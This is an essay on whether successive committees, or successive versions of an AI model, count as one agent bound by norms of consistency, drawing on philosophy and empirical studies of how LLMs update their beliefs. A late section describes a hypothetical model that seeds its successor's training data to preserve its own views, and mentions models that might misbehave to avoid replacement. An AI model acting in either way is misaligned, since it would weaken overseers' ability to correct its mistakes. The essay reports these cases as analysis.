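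The proposal also gives the board a way to decide whose values to count. The founders earned their say through their work, so a later cohort that spent the endowment on expensive retreats would have little claim, as would former members of a planning committee who left their successors nothing of value. A diachronic norm of consistency, by contrast, would apply to any past cohort of the same agent, however little it did for the present one.

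Hedden may be able to accept the reason about sacrifice. If it rests on gratitude to a benefactor, it should apply in the same way whether the benefactor was your younger self, your mother or a stranger. The present board would owe the founders consideration even if the foundation counted as a new agent, so the reason doesn't depend on identity over time. But then the debt looks like a moral one, similar to what a committee owes a family that relied on its rulings, and a board that ignored the founders might be ungrateful without being irrational.

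Giving weight to past values would reduce reversals but not prevent them. Suppose each new board gives 75% of the weight to its own values and 25% to its predecessors'. Today's board plans mainly by its own values, but those values will have at most a quarter of the weight once the next board takes over. To rule out reversals, every board would have to use the same weights for the same people, including members who have not yet joined and whose values nobody knows.

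## What makes successive members or model versions one agent

On Pettigrew's proposal, the charitable foundation's new board would owe its founders some consideration even if the foundation counted as a new agent. A diachronic norm, by contrast, binds the new board only if the old board's decisions were in some sense its own. Hedden treats this dependence on identity as a reason to reject such norms. Anyone who wants to keep them has to say what makes successive stages one agent.

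The planning committee can serve as a test. After three years, none of its nine founding members remains, and the current members have inherited two decisions. One approved a house on a flood plain, for reasons recorded in the minutes, and the committee has just received an identical application. The other chose the north end of town for a new footbridge, although the south end was equally good. Nobody has ordered materials for the bridge yet.

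### A commitment to think as one

The philosopher Carol Rovane holds that an agent is just a set of suitably related thoughts and actions. What makes them one agent is a commitment to rational unity, which is an effort to remove contradictions among the thoughts, accept what they imply, rank options without circularity, and act on what the thoughts jointly support.

Rovane starts from the widely accepted point that any agent must be committed to meeting requirements of this kind. She argues that the converse also holds, so wherever there is such a commitment, there is an agent. In her view, an agent doesn't also need to have a soul or be a single living human being. A soul or a human being could take on the commitment only through thoughts that include a recognition of which other thoughts they have to fit with, and she concludes that those thoughts are already enough for agency.

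On this account an agent can be larger or smaller than a human being. She imagines a philosophy department designing its doctoral programme. If the professors simply argue and vote, then when a student asks why she must take logic, they can tell her only that the vote went that way. To give a better answer, the department must collect every consideration that bears on the question, whichever professor thought of it, and work out what they jointly support. The resulting reasons belong to the department, and perhaps no professor holds all of them. The professors have a reason to do this because they share the project of running a coherent degree.

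On Rovane's view, replacing all the members doesn't matter in itself. If the present planning committee treats the considerations in the old minutes as ones it must answer, because it wants a coherent planning policy, then the old and new members' thoughts belong to one agent. The committee may decide that the flood-plain approval was a mistake, but it can't refuse the identical application and still treat the approval as sound. If the new members instead read the minutes as a record of what other people thought, they are a new agent. Ignoring the minutes might then be a moral failing, but it need not be irrational.

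So the later committee is bound only if it has taken up the earlier one's project, and she doesn't think anyone has to. She says the same about a single human life, which need not contain any lifelong project. Even then, the commitment requires only an answer to the old reasons, which supported both sites for the footbridge equally, so the committee can move the bridge without contradicting anything.

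### Positions that stay on the books

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if we can predict and explain its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires, and can argue with it as we would with a person. This works only if the group's positions are at least minimally rational, which majority voting does not guarantee. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with avowed purposes will run into the same kind of clash as the drainage committee, whose majorities believed three things that could not all be true. To resolve it, the group has to hold its own positions to the standards of reason, and it is not enough for each member to be reasonable separately.

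The clash can arise over several meetings. Suppose the drainage committee votes in January that the culvert is blocked and in March that heavy rain is coming, and in June a different majority votes that these are not both true. Even if no member has changed her mind, the committee must overrule June's majority or withdraw one of its earlier positions. It would face the same choice if half the members had retired in May, because its earlier votes would still stand.

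This explains how a past vote can constrain people who had no part in it. But the committee's fault in June is that it holds three conflicting positions at once. That is a synchronic fault, so a time-slice theorist can condemn it too. The constraint ends once the committee withdraws the January position. The planning committee must therefore either withdraw the policy behind the flood-plain approval or apply it to the new application, and it is free to move the footbridge by passing a motion.

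List and Pettit regard human beings as natural persons, who remain whole agents while they run an artificial agent together. Rovane thinks instead that the professor's thoughts about the degree belong to the department, and that the rest of her thoughts belong to an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. If Rovane is right, part of the department's own thinking disappears when a professor retires, unless her colleagues have taken it up. If List and Pettit are right, the professor hands over her role in running the department.

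### The stage and the whole person

In *Guard against temptation*, Gold (2021) treats both the stage and the whole person as units of agency, and a stage can reason as either. In her example, she prefers one biscuit to none, and none to two, both before and after tea, but once she has eaten one she wants a second. If each stage acts on its own preferences, and the first foresees that a later one would eat a second biscuit, the best it can do is leave the packet closed, although every stage prefers one biscuit to none.

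Team reasoning, a theory that economists and philosophers developed for groups, offers a way out. A player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?" and then does her part. Likewise, the stage that wants a second biscuit can ask what the person as a whole should do and play its part by stopping. This is rational from the stage's present perspective, so Gold needs no diachronic norm to explain it. An earlier intention works like a coach's instructions, so later stages don't have to work out the plan again. Remembering it may also prompt a stage to think of itself as part of the person.

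Thinking this way matters most to a committee when the benefits depend on several terms of office. Suppose a sea wall protects nobody until three successive committees have each paid for a third of it. Each third costs 3 and the finished wall is worth 12, so the wall should be built. But a later committee that thinks only of its own term will spend the money on something else. Suppose each of the two later committees has a probability q of seeing itself as part of the longer project, and the third pays only if the second did. The expected value of starting is then 12q² − (3 + 3q + 3q²), which is positive only if q is above about 0.77. The game theorist Michael Bacharach called this kind of reasoning circumspect team reasoning. It looks for the best joint plan while allowing for team members who may not take part.

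Gold compares the stages of a person to successive governments. Each government can repeal the laws it inherits, but a law stays in force until one does. The later planning committee is in the same position. If its members identify with the committee as a body that lasts from term to term, it is rational for them to carry out the inherited plan as long as it is still the best plan for that body. If they identify only with the nine current members, it is rational to set the plan aside.

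Gold thinks instrumental reasoning, which finds the best means to given ends, cannot settle whether the members are mistaken to identify with only the nine of them, because their ends depend on which unit they identify with. The larger benefits of cooperation over time don't settle it either, since the same reasoning would favour still larger units, up to the whole of humanity. She sketches two other grounds for favouring the person as the unit. The first, which she finds in Christine Korsgaard's work, is that many of our projects make sense only if we regard ourselves as lasting. The second is Michael Bratman's idea that planning agents have good reason to want to govern themselves over time. She notes that the first might sometimes lead us to identify with a group, which would fit the committee's case. But neither implies that members who think only of their own term are failing to take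 suitable means to their ends.

### Activities that take time

The accounts so far begin with the agent. Ferrero's *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (2012) begins with what agents do, particularly activities that take a long time to complete. People who undertake them have limited opportunities to act, limited time to think, and priorities that may change. Ferrero proposes a constraint for each of the first two difficulties.

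Under the first constraint, if you intend to carry out a long activity, you must believe that you will approve of it until it is finished, as long as you remain able to do it. If the founding committee had expected later members to despise its ten-year drainage programme, it could not rationally have intended the programme as something the committee would do together over ten years. It could have signed a contract with heavy cancellation fees, but that would have been a way of forcing its successors to continue.

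The second constraint concerns decisions you remember but whose reasons you no longer have in view. If time for deliberation is short, and you think you have remembered the decision correctly and it is still warranted, you should keep it, and you don't have to recheck the reasons. It is usually enough that you are in no better position to judge now than you were then. A committee with forty applications to hear this month should therefore let most old decisions stand. If the minutes are lost, the constraint doesn't apply. Ferrero allows that both constraints are synchronic, because they govern what you believe and intend at one time.

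Bratman proposes a fully diachronic norm, on which it is irrational to drop an intention while you remain confident that your grounds for it are adequate. In the footbridge case, the grounds for both sites are as good as they ever were. Bratman's norm would require the committee to keep to the north site, provided that the committee is one agent throughout, whereas Ferrero would allow it to switch to the south. They would agree on the north if a firm had already cut steel to fit the northern bank, since the north would then be the better choice.

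Bratman argues that agents who keep switching between equally good plans fail to govern themselves. Ferrero replies that a habit of switching wastes time and effort, which is a good reason for a general policy against it but doesn't make each switch irrational. His reply seems right about the bridge. A single change of site that wastes nothing is hard to fault, especially when the people who change it never chose the first site.

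Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, also asks whether being a single agent over time requires anything more. He finds one pressure that extends over time, which is against discarding beliefs you have retained when you don't even suspect that your memory is faulty or that you were badly placed to judge. But he thinks this pressure has nothing special to do with identity. He describes someone who only proves mathematical theorems, a few steps at a time. A series of different thinkers could do the same work if each received the earlier results as immediately as if remembering them, and each would be wrong to discard those results arbitrarily.

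Ferrero is more cautious about intentions. A plan rests on the priorities of whoever made it, and taking over someone else's plan can threaten your control of your own life. So the new committee ought to accept its predecessors' flood measurements unless it has reason to doubt them, but it may judge for itself whether their building programme suits the town. Showing that the committee is still the same agent would make little difference, because a person's values can change completely while she remains the same person, and her old plans may then appeal to her no more than a stranger's.

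### A circle between unity and the norm

It would be circular to say that the committee must be consistent because it is one agent, and that it is one agent because it is consistent. Ferrero says the problem arises because attitudes must cohere before we can credit them to a single subject, but whether there is a single subject depends partly on which attitudes we can credit to it.

Rovane can avoid the circle because, on her account, a commitment makes the agent, and a person or group can have a commitment without living up to it. Joining a chess club, for example, binds people to its rules whether or not they obey them. But her norm does not apply to anyone who hasn't made such a commitment. If Fickle Frank has no project that links his breakfast to his lunch, his opinions at those times need not belong to one agent, and he does not violate her norm by switching. Many people who call Frank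 irrational will not accept that he can avoid the charge by having no long-term projects.

It would be worse to say that unity requires actual consistency, because a committee that reversed itself for no reason would then become a different committee, and no committee could ever break the norm of consistency. List and Pettit avoid this problem by requiring only a modicum of rationality, which allows for lapses. But if a committee remains one agent after an unexplained reversal, its unity cannot have depended on avoiding that reversal. The argument shows that a committee needs to be consistent on the whole, but not what is wrong with any particular lapse. Fran's case suggested something similar, since switching every day was much harder to defend than switching once.

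Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about how a group agent begins. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but an undertaking seems to need an agent to make it. One answer is that each founder can individually agree to accept the results of a procedure, and the group agent comes into existence as they use it. Townsend suggests that other people's recognition of the group as an agent may also play a part. The planning committee has this recognition, since builders cite its old rulings and officials enforce them whatever the new members think of their predecessors. This helps explain why the committee seems to be the same agent, but outsiders' expectations are hardly enough to make a reversal irrational.

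### Do coherence norms reach language models?

All of this applies to a language model only if it can have attitudes that ought to fit together. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. They also propose measuring how strongly a model believes something from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With this measure, we could ask whether a model's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability without first settling whether it is conscious or has a personality.

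But we can't infer from coherence within one version how that version ought to fit with the next. Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for deciding when something inside a language model counts as a belief, but they hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable when the weights change. They have good reason to hesitate. Training is often meant to change what a model treats as true, and a rule against such changes would forbid corrections as well as mistakes. Requiring stability would also assume that the model before training and the model after it are one believer, which is the point in dispute.

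It is also unclear which thing should be consistent. When people complain that an AI assistant has changed its mind, they may be talking about a single conversation, a model version holding thousands of conversations at once, the series of versions sold under one name, or the whole service, including the staff who run it. Two replies in the same conversation can contradict each other, and the transcript shows both. If two users get different answers from the same version on the same afternoon, the difference is not a change over time, and at most it shows that the version's answers are unreliable. For a reversal between versions, the question is whether the series or the service is an agent.

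### One name, two kinds of successor

Suppose a company sells a planning assistant under a single product name. In March the town surveyor asks it about the old culvert, and it advises, with calculations, that the culvert will probably survive a heavy flood. In June the company fine-tunes the model to give shorter answers. In December it replaces the model with one trained from scratch and adds a feature that supplies the surveyor's earlier exchanges, including the March calculations, whenever he asks a question. The June version had no access to those exchanges. The June and December versions both tell him that the culvert will probably fail.

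| Account | June version (fine-tuned, no record) | December version (trained anew, with the record) |
|---|---|---|
| Rovane | Has no access to the March reasons, so it can't treat them as its own | Could treat them as its own, if it can have commitments at all |
| List and Pettit | Part of a larger agent if the company keeps the service's positions consistent | The same |
| Gold | Could reason as part of the series, but has no earlier plan to follow | Could reason as part of the series and follow the earlier plan |
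| Ferrero | Has retained nothing about the culvert that it could wrongly reject | Should not reject the March result arbitrarily |

Most people would probably say that the June version is closer to the original, since its weights are nearly the same. Parfit's psychological continuity would also favour it, at least if we count traits and habits. But on Rovane's view, the December version has the better claim to be the same agent as the March version, because only it can take the earlier calculations into account. If it reverses the advice without addressing them, it may be open to a criticism that doesn't apply to the June version.

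All this depends on whether the December version can commit itself to anything. Rovane distinguishes a commitment from a tendency by asking whether the agent treats its failures as occasions for self-criticism. A language model can easily apologize when a user points out a contradiction, but developers train models to reply politely, so the apology is weak evidence of self-criticism. Experiments on how models describe their own identity are similarly hard to interpret.

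On List and Pettit's account, the company, rather than the weights, seems to make successive versions one agent. Its staff write policies, test each new version against them and correct versions that depart from them, which is a way of imposing reason on the service as a whole. If one policy is that the assistant must never certify a structure as safe, and the December version certifies a bridge, the service has contradicted itself, and the company must fix the model or change the policy. This holds whether the version was fine-tuned or trained anew. The company probably has no position on the culvert, however, so the service has not reversed one in its advice about it.

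On Gold's account, either version could reason about what the whole series of assistants should do about the surveyor's drainage plan. Whether a version does so may depend on its training or instructions, so in practice the developer chooses the unit of agency. The developer's reasons are probably commercial or related to safety. Even very good reasons of this kind need not make it irrational for a version to work only on the question in front of it.

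Ferrero's description of thinkers who pass results to one another fits what happens in December well. The earlier exchange reaches the new model as text, in much the same form as its own replies. Both of Ferrero's grounds for rejecting a retained belief may apply, since someone could have altered the text and the March model may have been a worse judge of drainage. The December version should have a good reason for setting the old result aside, but it could easily have one.

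Plans may pass more easily between model versions than between successive committees. An incoming committee member has her own priorities and may reasonably resent being tied to someone else's. When an assistant helps with a drainage plan, the priorities are mostly the surveyor's, and he is the same person in December as he was in March. If the plan still suits him, his current wishes give the new version a good reason to continue with it.

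### Promises and other people's reliance

A new government can repeal its predecessor's laws, but Gold notes that it is also bound by treaties its predecessor signed, as people are bound by their promises. Unlike a law, which is the government's own decision, a treaty gives another party a claim that only that party can waive. Similarly, the planning committee may move the footbridge if it prefers the southern site, but if the founding members promised a school at the north end that the bridge would be there, only the school can release the committee from that promise.

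This kind of obligation doesn't require the new members to be the same agent as the old ones in any deep sense. Someone who inherits a house from her uncle generally takes it subject to the mortgage, though she and her uncle are different people. The new members are bound because the founders had the authority to make promises in the committee's name, and because the office they have taken over comes with its existing obligations as well as its powers. A remark one founder made over lunch would not bind anyone else. Time-slice theorists can accept all of this, because a promise to the school is a moral or legal matter between the committee and the school.

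A family that bought land in reliance on the committee's rulings usually has a different kind of claim. Suppose they paid $60,000 for a plot on the flood plain that would be worth $90,000 with planning permission and $20,000 without it. If the committee had promised them permission, it would owe them permission or something as good, which would leave them with land and money worth $90,000 in total. If they merely relied on its record, the more natural complaint is that buying the plot left them $40,000 worse off. The committee could pay them for that loss and still refuse permission for the house.

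How much a group owes also depends on whether the reliance was reasonable. The family's claim would be weak if the committee had announced a new flood survey before they bought. Public bodies and companies can therefore limit what they owe by saying clearly which of their positions may change, and when. Giving notice means that a later reversal will harm fewer people, though it doesn't make the reversal more rational.

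Companies can also be bound by what their AI products tell people. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant tells a patient that it will warn her about any medicine that reacts badly with her blood thinner, and she stops reading the labels. The pharmacy later switches to a new model, which has no record of the conversation and gives no warning when she orders a common painkiller. As with the forgotten penicillin allergy, the new model has made no error of reasoning. But the pharmacy was responsible for keeping the assistant's promise, because it had put the assistant in a position to make it and the patient reasonably took it seriously. The pharmacy could have passed her record to the new model, or told her before the change that the warnings would stop.

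## Tests and records of successive AI model versions

When the pharmacy replaces its assistant's model, it can put the same questions to the old and new versions and count the differences. The count means little by itself, because a single version may also give two users different answers or change its answer during a conversation. Researchers have measured both kinds of instability within single versions, and these measurements provide a baseline for comparing one version with the next.

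### How one version responds to evidence

Researchers need a model's credences to check whether it follows Conditionalization. *BASIL* (2025) treats the probabilities a model gives when asked as its "beliefs", without assuming that they match anything inside the model.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models on medical records. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and weight, and obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new probability. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely those measurements were in people with and without diabetes. If a model starts at 0.4 and estimates that the new measurements are three times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it, Bayes'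 rule gives 0.67. A new probability of 0.9 would be off by 0.23.

The average squared gap was 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six. A squared gap of 0.06 corresponds to about 24 percentage points, and 0.25 to 50 points. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the real diagnoses worse after seeing all the measurements than before.

These gaps do not show which number was wrong. Few doctors could say how likely a particular combination of blood pressure and glucose is among diabetics, so a model may have updated sensibly but estimated the likelihoods badly.

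Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether a model's updates at least rise and fall with those its own likelihoods require. In one example, a conversation about literature, the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that she prefers social observers. They tested pre-trained-only models from five families, with up to 14 billion weights. The correlation between actual and required updates was positive for every model and generally higher for larger ones. In the Llama 3 family, it was 0.66 for a model with 1.2 billion weights and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But all the models updated too little. When the likelihoods required multiplying the odds by 10, the larger Llama model typically multiplied them by about 3.

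Imran and colleagues obtained each probability from a separate run of the model, so nothing in their experiment held an opinion and later revised it. The weights already determine how the model will respond to each prompt, with or without the evidence. A mismatch among its answers is therefore like a mismatch between the bridge engineer's Monday credences and her Monday plan, and a time-slice theorist can criticise the model as readily as a defender of diachronic norms can.

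Newer models have a different problem. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and recorded the probability the model gave the hypothesis after each. Half the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were not significantly more accurate, by Brier score, than always answering 0.5.

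Igoe and colleagues found that every model they tested overreacted to individual results. The worst was Qwen3-30B, an open model, when it answered without reasoning first. If it multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by 10 after seeing a result, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Starting from a probability of 0.5, it would have moved to 0.91 instead of about 0.57. The frontier models overreacted less. The researchers warn that their method exaggerates the overreaction of models that state a probability in words, because they sampled each answer only once and some of the movement is noise.

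This result is compatible with the finding that smaller models update too little. Imran and colleagues compared each model with its own likelihoods, and Igoe and colleagues compared theirs with what turned out to be true. A model could conditionalize perfectly and still fail Igoe and colleagues' test because it misjudged how much evidence the experiments provided.

A third test requires neither likelihoods nor right answers. If you expect your credence to rise from 0.7 to 0.8, you should already be at 0.8, so your starting credence should not predict which way it will move. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this to models by measuring how well their initial probabilities predict the change that follows. If answers that start at 0.7 tend to end at 0.8, and answers that start at 0.3 tend to end at 0.2, the model is becoming more confident in its first guesses. But a high score may not reflect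 bad reasoning. If a model gives 0.7 to claims that are true nine times in ten, good evidence will tend to raise that probability, and Igoe and colleagues found that frontier models were underconfident in roughly this way.

Conditionalization also implies that the order of the evidence does not matter. Igoe and colleagues showed models the same results in different orders and found that some gave extra weight to whatever came first. In one model, this bias changed the odds by a factor of about 1.26. Hedden's rule also forbids the bias, because the total evidence is the same in either order. So these experiments can show that a model updates badly, but they do not help us choose between the time-slice view and its rivals.

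### What to count as the model's opinion

The results also depend on where researchers look for the model's opinion. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared what models said about an opponent in a repeated game with what a simple classifier could read from their internal activations. The internal estimates were more accurate in four cases out of five, and in the early rounds their updates were closer to what Bayes' rule requires. But by round 10 of the simplest games, the correlation between the internal updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its starting value. When the researchers altered the internal estimates directly, the model's play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials in those games, where chance would be 50%.

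Pal and colleagues asked models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet on the same questions at given odds. At most 79% of the time, a model bet on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so they understood the task. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies decisions that depend on one unknown yes-or-no fact, and finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs that would explain their choices, especially in highly capable models.

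Anyone who says that a new version has changed its mind therefore has to say whether its words, its choices or its internal states have changed. A successor might give the surveyor the same probability as before that the culvert will fail, but recommend spending the money on something else.

### Holding a position through a long exchange

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its position, gave it a task, and then asked again. In one condition, the model debated a model from another company for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request. In another, it read up to 80,000 words by political writers. The table shows how often models switched sides.

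| Model | Stated position, after debate | Choice of action, after debate | Stated position, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% |

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its stated positions. GPT-5 switched its stated position 72.7% of the time when the other model tried to persuade it only by presenting information. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the change in actions kept growing as the exchange went on.

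Whether the switching was a mistake depends on why it happened. A good argument can be a reason to change your mind about a moral dilemma, and so can learning that a capable judge disagrees. After a debate, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that started at 80, met an opponent at 20 and split the difference would move 30 points, but a model that simply gave in could move just as far. *BeliefShift* (2026) is a benchmark designed to test whether models revise their opinions in response to evidence or drift under conversational pressure.

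Pal and colleagues used simpler pressure, telling a model, without giving a reason, that its answer was wrong. A bare objection is weak evidence, so a model should give up shaky answers more readily than confident ones. On a scale from 1, where a model always does this, to −1, where it does the reverse, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below zero on one set of hard science questions, where it was somewhat more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

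Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test from psychology. At each of 20 steps, a model could take one point and stop, or wait for two points at the end. They ran the game 84,540 times with eight mostly small models, often telling them to play a child or someone who craved marshmallows. They report that the models took the early reward in 17.6% of runs, but their count of 14,025 such runs gives 16.6%.

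Steady impatience could explain a model that takes the point at once, but not one that waits fifteen steps and then takes it, because by then the wait for the two points is much shorter than when it first held out. The model may have changed its mind, or it may have given in by chance. A model with a constant 1% chance of giving in at each step will give in at some point in 18% of twenty-step runs. The models' written explanations do not settle which happened. Models that gave in late cited fatigue far more often than those that gave in early, although a model has no obvious way to get tired over twenty short turns.

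### What a negative flip measures

Comparisons between versions became prominent in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The study showed that a model could get worse at a task while keeping the same name.

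Engineers call an item a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the town surveyor has 100 questions with known answers, and the planning assistant's correct answers rise from 80 to 85 when the company replaces the model.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
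| Old version wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

There are 6 negative flips and 11 positive ones, and 80 − 6 + 11 = 85. These counts cannot be worked out from the accuracy figures alone, because the same rise could have come from 5 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 20 positive and 15 negative.

The difference matters to the surveyor because he has learned where the old assistant goes wrong. Suppose he checks its answers to the 20 questions it used to get wrong and trusts the other 80. He caught all of the old version's errors this way, but he misses 6 of the new version's, although it is more accurate overall. Until he learns the new version's weak spots, the old one is more useful to him. A company could reasonably prefer a successor that scores 84 with no negative flips to one that scores 85 with 6.

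Some flips happen by chance. Suppose two identical versions each answer any given question correctly nine times out of ten. A tester who asks each the same 100 questions once should expect about 9 negative flips and 9 positive ones. To avoid being misled, the tester can run the old version twice and count how often its answers differ.

Negative flips do not breach a norm of consistency. The six wrong answers are mistakes because they get the facts about drains and flood plains wrong, and they would be just as mistaken if the old version had never existed. A norm against unexplained reversals would also apply to the 11 positive flips, where the new version corrected the old one, and nobody wants to undo those corrections. Calling an error a flip adds only that somebody may have come to rely on the earlier correct answer.

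These counts also miss the cases in which a diachronic norm would matter most. When the surveyor asks whether to spend the year's money on the culvert or on a playground, there may be no correct answer. A tester can count how often the versions disagree about such questions, but that does not show whether either version made a mistake.

Two versions that give the same answer can also respond differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes this point about nine open models that estimated the chances of a repeated event, such as a biased coin landing heads. If one version bases an estimate of 0.6 on 6 heads in 10 tosses and another bases the same estimate on 60 heads in 100, then after five tails in a row the first should drop to 0.40 and the second only to 0.57. The study found that the weight the models gave to their evidence depended less on its amount than on its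 form, such as whether it came as a list of outcomes or as totals. Larger models did no better. So a company that wants a new version to behave like the old one should compare how they respond to new information as well as their first answers.

### What further training changes

Igoe and colleagues give an unusually clear record of a predecessor and its successors. They trained Qwen3-30B further on 32,000 cases from each of three areas of biology and called the resulting models Ibis0. Two of these models state a probability in words and were rewarded according to the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained with a different strictly proper score. Qwen3 had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5, while the classifier scored 0.177, the best of the three new models. The version that states a probability without first reasoning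 nearly stopped overreacting. When it multiplied the odds by 10, multiplying them by almost 8 would have matched the outcomes.

Keeping Ibis0 consistent with Qwen3 would mean giving up these gains. Ibis0 is closer to what Hedden calls an expert, because it has learned from thousands of cases how much such experiments are worth. If the two disagree about a gene, the user should go with Ibis0, and Qwen3 would do better to defer to it if it could. But when the researchers trained a model on two of the areas and tested it on the third, it kept 70% of the improvement in one area and only 26% in another. The user would therefore have less reason to prefer Ibis0 in a subject it was not trained on.

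More training can also make a model less coherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow task, usually to give them a particular flaw for study, often did, including on AI safety and their own nature. If a fine-tuned successor answers both yes and no to the same question, it has no settled view to compare with its predecessor's, so we cannot say whether it has kept or abandoned that view.

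Consistency does not always improve from one generation to the next, either. Imran and colleagues cite an earlier study that found GPT-4 no closer to Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, though more consistent in other ways. They suspect that the earlier study's measure penalised GPT-4 for giving more confident answers. They also tested a family of models at successive points in a single training run and found the later stages only slightly more coherent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

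All these comparisons concern how coherent each version is on its own. Two perfectly coherent versions could still disagree, as the cable manufacturer's purchasing models did when the trader profited from the gap between their prices.

### Which identity a model will accept

If unity over time depends on a commitment, as Rovane thinks, we might try asking models what they take themselves to be. Researchers have done this by giving a model a system prompt that describes it as its weights, as a character that could run on many systems, or as the whole line of versions. They then show it alternative descriptions and ask it to rate, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each. In the original experiment, the models clearly disliked a description that contained deliberate contradictions. The researchers also report that changing the description could alter a model's behaviour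 as much as giving it different goals.

A follow-up experiment added contradictory versions of six descriptions and ran 4,200 trials on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each coherent description got a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when the system prompt contained the contradictory description, keeping it got the highest average rating of all the options in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

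Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o accounted for most of this, since in every set-up they preferred whatever identity they had been given. GPT-4o seldom mentioned the contradictions. Of the two Claude models, which belong to the same product line, Opus 4.1 often missed contradictions in its own description while pointing them out in others. Opus 4.6 usually noticed them in its own but sometimes found reasons to keep the description anyway, for example by treating the contradictions as a test and setting them aside. The follow-up did not include margins of error, so the smaller differences between models may not be meaningful.

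These results suggest that a model's account of itself depends heavily on what someone has just told it. If the planning company's system prompt says that the December version is the same assistant that advised the surveyor in March, the December version will probably agree, and it might well agree if the prompt said the opposite. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether it has taken on the March version's reasons. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) similarly distinguishes talking like a stable self from being organised like one. A model may describe its values accurately even though they play no part in its next decision.

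*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) lists five things a system would need to remain the same interlocutor over time: memory of what matters, lasting goals, the ability to correct itself, stable views and manner, and a stable role. The system may change its views if it has a reason and says so. Natangelo argues that current models cannot meet this standard however large they get, because they keep nothing between calls and depend on text that someone supplies again each time. He bases this argument on how the systems work and reports no experiments.

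On his standard, the December version would do well if it noticed without prompting that its advice conflicted with the March calculations, explained what was wrong with them, and kept to the correction for the rest of the conversation. A tester could check for this by planting errors in some of the old calculations but not others. A version that does not treat the earlier reasoning as its own might merely repeat the old results, keeping the errors, or ignore the record, discarding the sound calculations as well.

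### What developers ask of successors

Developers' published rules deal more with what an old version may do to a new one than with what a new version owes an old one. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. According to the text published in January 2026, when Claude helps develop other models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it is working for. It should not steer them towards its own views about what training should aim for, or towards preserving its own traits. If the March version of an assistant added examples to the December version's training data so that its successor would share its opinion of the culvert, it would be breaking this rule, even if the opinion was correct.

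OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits them from pursuing self-preservation or trying to evade shutdown as goals in themselves. A model that follows this rule has no reason of its own to favor successors that resemble it. In both documents, the concern is people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. A version that made sure its successors agreed with it would also make its own mistakes harder to remove.

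Anthropic gives retiring models a limited say. In commitments published in November 2025, it undertook to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about the development and use of later models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. The arrangement resembles Pettigrew's proposal that past selves should count for something, except that nobody has fixed how much weight the old preferences should have, and it could be none. The identity experiments are also a reason for caution about the answers, since a differently worded interview might produce different preferences.

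Anthropic made these commitments partly because of the downsides for users, but also because researchers may want to study old models and because models might behave badly to avoid being replaced. It also mentioned that models might have interests of their own. None of these is a reason for the new model to think as the old one did.

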